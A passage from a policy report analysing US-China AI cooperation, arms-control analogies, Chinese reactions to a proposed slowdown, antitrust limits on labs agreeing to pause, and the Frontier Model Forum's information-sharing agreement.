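| Infrastructure | A jointly run computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable systems |
| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to improve a model |

Bucknall and colleagues found verification methods and shared protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation between rival governments. Verification checks a claim that a developer has already made, so it usually doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. It can also limit what the other side sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them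 in public and paying people to find faults. Protocols are even safer to work on together because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a model's abilities has to bring out its best performance. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to do this, and developers now build it into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation between rivals on evaluations or infrastructure, since a test for biased answers, for example, would reveal very little.

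Their ranking compares areas of cooperation by risk, not by how much good they would do. Two governments could jointly develop an excellent way to measure training runs without either agreeing to limit its own. Still, neither would accept a limit it couldn't verify, and both are more likely to trust a tool they built together.

The paper also reports that in early 2025 American researchers wrote AI papers with Chinese colleagues more often than with those of any other country. Some companies also worked across the border, but the two governments did much less together. They had held a dialogue on AI and agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments may have more power to make a deal, but researchers often start working with the other side long before governments do.

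### A joint American and Chinese lab

In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI published a far more ambitious proposal by Goldstein and Salib. They worry that a country falling behind might attack the leader while it still could. They don't think the two countries can disarm, as nuclear powers sometimes have, because giving up advanced AI would also mean losing new medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles saves money for other things.

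Unlike missiles, AI models can be copied for almost nothing. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and neither would gain military dominance. But a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

Goldstein and Salib propose making the shared lab the best in the world. It would merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would hire the best researchers and acquire the most compute, so a secret project would have worse staff and fewer chips. The lab would adapt each model into an American and a Chinese version, and each country would get roughly half the compute for running them.

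The plan is weakest in its answer to secret development. A secret project could start from the joint lab's latest model, which its government would have anyway, and improve it in private. The researchers could also bring home everything they learned at the lab. Each government would then have to verify that the other was not holding back chips and talented people, which is much the same problem the lab was meant to solve. If AI can increasingly improve itself, even a small secret project might make a lot of progress.

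The plan also asks for the most cooperation on shared infrastructure and frontier knowledge, which Bucknall and colleagues found to be the riskiest areas. It would require the United States to give up its lead and an advantage in chips it has spent years protecting.

Sharing only some discoveries may be easier to sustain. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a mathematical model of competition between states, finds conditions under which a leader does this to give those behind it less reason to join the race. The arrangement can work even when nobody can verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Because the leader would stay ahead, Washington would prefer this to a merger, though Beijing presumably would not.

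### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

The strongest objection to the cold war comparison is that AI inspectors have nothing equivalent to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research into the inner workings of models can't yet do so either.

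The treaty that bans biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. Biology, like AI, has many peaceful uses, and the treaty has no formal system of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that countries have notoriously violated it. They could also violate Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Brundage and Werner propose that the two countries track compute, which is physical, and use the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for working out how. The cold war precedent can't establish whether this is technically possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where verification fails, some scholars would rely on shared norms, openness about military plans and contact between experts. These measures might be enough in an assurance game, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted to cheat.

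AI is also a commercial product, and a government that restrains it gives up tax revenue and growth. Brundage and Werner reply that the superpowers competed to sell nuclear power plants abroad while they were limiting nuclear weapons. But it is easier to distinguish a power plant from a bomb than to distinguish a model that writes software from one that attacks it. The same training often produces both abilities, so limiting the dangerous one would cost AI companies more than limiting nuclear weapons cost the companies that sold power plants.

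The American government may not want a treaty. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States needs little from other countries because it could change how AI companies behave through its own laws. Those laws could change how American companies behave, but they would not slow a Chinese lab. The newsletter post *America First* suggests that this may not matter if Chinese labs make progress mainly by copying American models, though the post calls this idea speculation. Brundage and Werner think China will build very powerful AI sooner or later, in which case the United States will eventually want something from Beijing.

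Finally, treaties are slow to negotiate, but governments can act before they have one. The test ban took eight years and SALT I two and a half, whereas Amodei fears that agents could hijack computers across the internet within a year. The closest cold war precedent for an AI pause is probably the halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958. That August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the end of October, and the Soviet Union stopped testing in early November. The two countries and Britain then went nearly three years without a test, although they had no treaty and no inspectors.

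The informal moratorium on nuclear testing ended abruptly when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. It did so two days later, and the United States followed within about two weeks. An informal pause on training AI might begin quickly, but a government could break it without announcing anything, and its rival might not find out for months.

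## The Chinese case against a pact that leaves China out

Moscow was a party to the nuclear talks from the start. Amodei, by contrast, wants to leave agreement with China until last and widen the American lead in the meantime. Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked his essay within two days. Some Chinese critics dismissed the idea of a slowdown as a trick, while others objected mainly to its terms. That difference affects what Beijing might eventually sign.

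### Who objected, and to what

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was asked about the essay on 14 September and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate and to say how China judged the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. Guo didn't mention such weapons. According to Sina's account of the briefing, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly safeguards against losing control of it need to improve, and that a few countries or companies could not find an effective solution alone. He didn't oppose slowing down in either reply, but he objected to describing China as a threat and to leaving other countries out.

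The commerce ministry issued a harsher statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, in response to American security agencies that had accused Chinese labs of distilling American models. It said Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly over computing power, and was using the state to serve the interests of individual companies, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation, as Amodei later recommended. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

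The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. He and Amodei each think AI is most dangerous in the other's country. A slowdown by American labs would presumably suit Chen, though he did not ask for one.

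State newspapers were blunter than the foreign ministry. *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the nationalist tabloid Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei wants to cut off China's supply of technology first and then negotiate a slowdown from a stronger position. China Daily, the party's main English-language paper, said the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. Its editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, compared the American labs to a club that writes its rules before announcing who is invited. The editorial also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. These papers reflect the official mood, but what they publish doesn't bind the government.

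Academics and industry analysts also criticised Amodei, mostly in interviews with Global Times, which chose whom to quote. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, thinks Amodei is partly protecting his company. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than Anthropic's and popular with developers, and new restrictions would keep their makers away from American technology. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain when people believe their technology will decide the fate of nations. Governments then treat the companies as "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Both men's remarks appear in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

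American critics such as Karpf make the same complaint about Amodei's motives, and it may well be fair. But a self-interested plan can still be good, and Liu himself said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua went further, saying, "No company will actually slow down." That is too strong, because OpenAI had already briefly paused some of its training.

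The Chinese labs have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) did not immediately respond to questions about the distillation charges, according to the Associated Press article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. That explains why a lab would resent the controls, but it doesn't show whether the lab would accept a slowdown if the controls ended.

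### Why chip controls weaken the offer

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, made the most serious objection in the same Global Times article as Xiao and Liu. He argued that Amodei admits a global slowdown needs China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models so that the American lead grows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told KPBS that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

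American chip controls would stay in place whether or not Beijing signed a speed limit on AI, and by signing, Chinese labs would give up some of their chance of catching up. American restraint wouldn't depend much on China's signature either. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows. China would therefore gain only a lower risk of disaster. That could be enough to persuade a government that was very frightened of AI, but one that mainly feared the United States would refuse.

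The controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making comparable ones. Until then, American policy had been to stay a few generations ahead. *China's Pushback Against the US* (2025), from the Indian think tank ORF, quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", which is almost the same as Amodei's wording.

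Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. Washington barred the first of these in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which was weak enough to be legal. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share.

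The US government was meanwhile trying to contain China's chip industry. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden-era rule on exporting AI chips worldwide, but warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might violate American export controls. In *Future tech competition*, an opinion piece for China Daily, Huang and Guo (2025) saw a shift from technical superiority alone towards market presence. If they are right, selling China second-best chips also serves American interests by keeping customers away from Huawei.

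In May 2026 Beijing had still not approved shipments of the H200 chip, and Trump told reporters that China "chose not to" buy it because China wanted to develop its own, according to a news report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Restrictions on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment were still in place in September, when Amodei called for keeping them.

### What Chinese officials and researchers propose instead

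Guo proposed a global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel, as the alternative to a pact among democracies. China has reason to prefer this because a coalition of democracies excludes it by definition, while at the UN it has a veto in the Security Council and many allies among poorer countries that want access to AI.

But much of what China promotes there has little to do with slowing AI down. Chen reports that in July Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, told the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI. China has also sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These efforts could produce common standards and win support from countries that neither superpower speaks for, but they would not limit anyone's training runs.

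Chinese authorities do acknowledge that people could lose control of AI. On 14 September, the day of Guo's first reply, they published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory responses. Tom's Hardware reports that the national standards body and the internet regulator have also warned that AI may develop beyond human control. So Amodei and Beijing share some worries, even if Beijing gives them less weight.

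The most detailed ideas come from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. After Trump and Xi met in September, Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, described the AI race as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each side calls for a slowdown while speeding up, she wrote, because neither wants to pause alone. Her description fits an assurance game equally well. Li also suggested in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the two countries might find a way to control the pace of development together, which is close to what Amodei wants in his third step.

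Li attached conditions, writing that responsible countries should not use core technology as a bargaining chip or cut global supply chains in the name of national security. In an earlier article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, she distinguished healthy competition, in which each country innovates for itself, from harmful competition, in which one country cuts off another's supplies. An agreement that met her conditions would have to address the chip controls.

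Her colleague Liu Chong wants to separate the two. At the end of September he proposed a minimal system for managing AI risks that would survive even if technological competition got worse, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim, which credits the South China Morning Post. Under his proposal, neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy.

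Liu wants to begin with shared terms for risk. The two governments, their companies and their researchers would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk means developers should slow or stop training. He doubts that anyone can draw a fixed red line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology changes so quickly, so governments would instead adjust their response as the risk changed.

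The flexibility of Liu's system would let a government that wanted to continue a training run argue that the risk had not risen enough to stop. A fixed limit of the kind Pachocki proposed may be in the wrong place, but it is fairly clear when somebody crosses it. Liu's shared terms would be useful sooner for an incident channel. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments must agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other.

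Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced models are closed. American labs would give up more than Chinese ones, several of which already publish their models' weights. But published weights reveal little about what a developer is training next, which a rival would most need to know under a pacing agreement.

### Would lifting the controls buy cooperation?

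China's objection to the chip controls is partly a bargaining position. In September China agreed to talks on AI and to an incident channel while the controls were in force, so it evidently doesn't think they rule out every kind of agreement. Liu's proposal is further evidence of this. Sharing warnings requires little of China and does not affect its chances of catching up.

The objection is harder to dismiss for a limit on pace, because compute is one of the main things such a limit might restrict, and China would be accepting it with fewer good chips than its rival. But Chinese critics overlook that the first steps of Amodei's plan would slow American labs without requiring anything from Chinese ones. Chinese labs would then have more time to catch up, unless the controls fully offset the American slowdown. Global Times' experts describe that slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, but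 only the controls have that effect.

State media also say both that the controls have failed, citing the success of DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that they are a serious injustice. These claims are in tension, because if the controls have done little, lifting them would be a small concession and the United States could expect little in return. Both could be partly true if the controls raised costs without stopping progress, and Liang's complaint suggests that they did hurt at least one lab.

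The H200 is the nearest thing to a test, and the result isn't encouraging. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing hesitated to take them. That would fit Lee's general remark about the rivalry, that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. After the reversals over the H20, a Chinese official could reasonably expect any American permission to be temporary. Access to chipmaking equipment might be worth more to Beijing than chips, because it would help China make its own, but Washington would be much less willing to give it for the same reason.

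American officials mostly reply that the United States must keep its lead. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that China could "never get ahead" because it distils American models. That would give the United States some room to slow down, yet he also says that staying ahead is essential. Amodei takes the risk that China won't slow down more seriously. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

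Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries can currently go much beyond the modest results of the September summit. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, VOA reported. In his view, the controls are one part of a rivalry that would continue without them.

An American negotiator would also have a good reason not to lift the controls first, because China could accept the chips, use them to train better models and then decline to slow down. The natural compromise is to ease the controls in stages while China keeps to an agreed limit, and to restore them if it cheats. That would give Beijing something to gain by joining, which Amodei's plan lacks. But each stage would depend on whether Washington could tell if China was complying, and whether Beijing trusted Washington not to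 change its mind again.

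## Whether antitrust law lets American labs agree to slow down

Two American labs could agree to slow down without bargaining over chip controls or persuading Beijing, but their agreement would have to comply with American antitrust law. Amodei thinks labs need a waiver to coordinate on pace, Altman says OpenAI won't wait for one, and customers have already sued both their companies. Amodei and Altman may each be right about a different kind of agreement, because courts treat a shared warning far more leniently than an agreed limit on pace.

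### How Section 1 works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show that two or more companies made an agreement, and then that it restrained competition unreasonably.

The agreement need not be in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases, under which an understanding between competitors is enough, even if nobody acts on it. But companies don't break the law merely by watching each other and behaving alike, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007). Anthropic can wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, and OpenAI can decide to do the same, as long as they have no understanding with each other.

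OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and that consent might create an illegal agreement.

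The subscribers' lawsuit may well fail at this first step. They claim that the companies agreed largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite the July statement by lab employees, Huamani reports. But endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to a limit, and the July statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to a lab slowing down on its own. Their case would be much stronger if the labs had signed an agreement.

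If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. It assesses most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal "per se", so the court condemns them without hearing any justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually treated this way, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement because competitors promise each other not to develop or release products.

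In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on how many football games its members could televise. The Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because they are so likely to harm competition. Although it ruled against the association, it examined the television plan under the rule of reason, because teams can't hold a match unless they agree on some rules, such as the number of players.

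AI labs would struggle to use the same exception, because they can build and sell models without agreeing on anything. They might do better with another argument Felstead mentions, that judges have little experience with this type of agreement. But that would only lead a court to apply the rule of reason, under which the labs would have to defend the pause on its merits.

Safety may not count as a defence under antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't win by arguing that it was dangerous. Subscribers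 suing the labs make the same point, saying the labs may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs than to the engineers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the labs' products. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, which weakens this distinction. The labs could also argue that the engineers banned bidding on every project, however simple, whereas a pause might apply only to models that had failed a safety test.

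A lab's lawyers might advise against a joint pause even if they expected to win an antitrust suit. Felstead points out that a suit could last for years and that a lab that lost would pay three times the damages. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the agreement.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

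1. Developers or outside examiners test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
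4. The first developer secures the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A single company can take the first, second and fourth steps alone, so most of the legal trouble comes from the third and fifth. In the third step, a company takes its product off the market because another company's model failed a test. In the fifth, developers who voted on when to resume would be jointly deciding when to supply their customers, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that this could raise antitrust concerns. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is good support for the second step, but it doesn't show that the experts wanted a lab to stop because of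 a competitor's model.

The legal risk depends on which of the scheme's four versions the labs choose. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if labs pause voluntarily under public pressure, because they have not made an agreement, but such pressure has a poor record. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months, and Felstead notes that no lab did.

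A formal agreement is a contract with penalties for breaking it. Felstead considers such a contract very risky because a court could treat it as a plain output restriction and condemn it per se. Alaga and Schuett doubt that labs would sign one. A lab that signed could still pay the penalty and keep training.

In the third version, each lab signs separately with a common auditor, which also decides when the labs may resume. Alaga and Schuett prefer this version among those that don't need a new law. Felstead finds it easier to defend than a joint contract, because an independent auditor using objective tests would give the labs some argument for being judged under the rule of reason. But he thinks it could still work like an agreement between competitors, since each lab promises to stop when another lab's model fails.

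A legal requirement to pause avoids the antitrust problem altogether, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the main bill in Congress on the most powerful models, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review. None of these duties would require a pause. Amodei's November principles would go further by letting the authorities stop a training run.

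Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a private pause work also help prove that the labs made an agreement. The labs need firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could show a court the contract, the inspection reports and the penalty clause. The penalties might also be ineffective, because a court that found the contract illegal would be very unlikely to enforce it.

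### Which agreements are risky

Most kinds of agreement between labs carry less risk than a pause, although the details matter in every case.

| Kind of agreement | Likely legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Technical warnings reveal little about prices, output or business plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Tests of unreleased models can reveal a rival's capabilities and plans |
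| Common safety standards | Moderate | A standard can keep a competitor's model off the market |
| Limits on pace | High | Labs agree to improve their products more slowly |
| A full pause | Highest | Labs agree to stop developing or releasing products |

Threat sharing is the legally safest form of coordination because the government has already approved something very similar. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model for sharing warnings about AI, but says it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate their pace or release dates. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can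 Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks some AI safety research might already fall under that exemption, but would prefer Congress to make this explicit.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint testing and research some protection. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and a company that loses can limit what it pays to actual damages instead of triple damages. The law also covers certain bodies that write technical standards. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause and probably wouldn't protect a limit on pace. A mild limit wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a court that applies the per se rule doesn't consider how much harm the restriction did.

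It is harder to say whether antitrust law allows common standards. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set the safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes. A smaller lab could make this complaint about the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, even if its rules were sensible.

### Guidance and the waiver

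In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines for companies working with competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones", kinds of cooperation the agencies were unlikely to challenge, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should say. AI Central reports that comments closed in May and that no replacement had followed by the summer. In September the Justice Department was reportedly still considering one.

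One submission from the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a market-share threshold of 25% for joint research. Such a safety zone might help small labs more than OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose cooperation matters most. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, describes them as a duopoly at the frontier in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes.

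Officials have been friendlier to safety work than to a slowdown. In April Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies but that his team would still crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward was running the division, and he offered a meeting to any frontier lab that had a concern. Labs can't be sure that this attitude will last, because President Trump had already nominated someone else, Adam Candeub, in July to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

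Labs could also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" saying whether it would object. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter or new guidelines would make federal action less likely, but neither would stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Courts might find the agencies' guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq, but it would not give labs immunity.

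Only Congress can create a new exemption. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, while its terms were still under negotiation. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

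Ferguson and Sacks were both unsympathetic to the companies. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect large companies from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* adds that he doubted whether companies asking for both were sincere. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down without asking anyone's permission. He is right that each lab can do this alone. But he also suggested that they agree not to build superintelligence. Section 1 may forbid such an agreement, and his post wouldn't protect them in court.

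Others think the labs already have most of the freedom they need. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller likewise thinks people debating a waiver understate how much joint safety work existing law permits. Their view is persuasive for threat sharing and most testing, but it doesn't show that labs could lawfully agree to limit their pace. Kanter also worries that an exemption would protect a cartel.

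### The cartel objection

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they don't reject safety talks altogether, and they suggest how to structure them until Washington takes the lead.

According to The American Conservative, the labs spend enormous sums on training because each fears that a competitor will overtake it, so if they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. The magazine says that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. The labs would benefit in this way even if their chief executives cared only about safety, so proving their sincerity would not answer the objection.

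The magazine compares Amodei's plan with one from the Great Depression. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, wanted trade associations that would keep prices high, and his ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes of competition. The comparison is fair in one respect, because those codes also depended on an exemption from antitrust law. But a waiver for safety conversations wouldn't let the labs discuss prices. The broad exemption Koenig describes would be closer to what the magazine fears.

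The magazine also compares AI labs with railway companies, which it argues wanted the law to make them publish their rates so that none could secretly offer customers a discount. Historians disagree about how much the railways shaped that law, but open prices do make it easier to catch a company that undercuts a cartel. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators would serve the same purpose for AI labs. This complicates Felstead's point about verification, because the inspections that would show a lab was keeping a safety promise could also help to hold a cartel together.

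The magazine is less convincing when it says the labs would gain "virtual monopoly power". A cartel has trouble keeping its profits if outsiders are free to expand, and Amodei's rules would exempt companies well behind the frontier. Chinese labs would also be free to catch up unless they joined. The magazine says an agreement with China would remove that competition too, but Sacks, who shares its suspicion of the labs, thinks China is very unlikely to sign one.

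In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Instead it formed Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, warns that the members could use the arrangement to share sensitive information, and that Google could secure its browser while smaller competitors could not. If the members jointly decided to shut those competitors out, a court might hold that illegal per se.

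Singh's account doesn't establish that Glasswing's members agreed to exclude their rivals. It describes Anthropic forming the group and says that outsiders don't know how the company chose its members. A company that decides by itself whom to supply faces much less antitrust risk than a group that agrees to exclude its rivals. Glasswing isn't an agreement to slow down, but it shows that labs can have legitimate security reasons for an arrangement that also helps large companies.

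Felstead accepts much of the cartel objection and opposes a general exemption for AI labs. He would amend the research law so that companies could restrict output only in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and only for a limited time under a process that others could review. A lab that only wanted to save money would then need a safety reason to pause. It might still look for one, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A public body would therefore have to choose, or at least approve, the tests that could trigger a pause.

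### Agreements with a Chinese lab

Section 1 would also apply to an agreement between OpenAI and DeepSeek. It covers trade "with foreign nations" as well as trade between American states, and a promise to release fewer models would affect American customers wherever the other lab was based. The Chinese lab might argue that Beijing had ordered it to take part, but this wouldn't excuse its American partner. A plaintiff would also find it easier to collect damages from a company in California than from one in China, so the American lab would bear most of the risk.

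In an essay published in June, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A private agreement on those terms would carry the highest antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett note that some scholars think this kind of cooperation could also break European Union law. A waiver from Congress wouldn't protect labs from EU law, which could matter to Mistral and to any American lab that sells in Europe.

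A treaty would largely avoid the antitrust problem for the same reason a statute would. Governments would make the agreement and then order their own labs to comply, which in the United States would probably take an act of Congress. The orders would have to be specific, because if a treaty merely encouraged labs to work out their own limits, the labs would still be making a private agreement with their competitors.

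A private agreement between American labs to slow down carries as much risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act as an agreement with a Chinese lab. But American labs have the advantage of sharing a legislature, which could solve the problem by ordering them to slow down.

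## What Western labs have agreed with one another

Antitrust law leaves American labs fairly free to share warnings and test each other's models, so their record in these areas is a good test of how well they cooperate. By the end of November 2026, they had a written agreement on sharing threat information, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models, and most of the main American labs had accepted loose common standards. No two labs had announced a joint pause or a shared limit on the pace of development.

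### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI and Mistral did not. The Forum invited companies that built frontier models, were committed to safety, and would share research and take part in joint projects, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). These criteria did not limit what a member could build. They also did not mention nationality, so they did not formally exclude Chinese labs.

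It took the members 20 months to agree on how to warn each other of danger. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all of them had signed, after a year of working out the scope and the legal protections with their lawyers. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
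- threats, such as people trying to break into a model or tamper with it
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at hacking, designing weapons or acting without human direction

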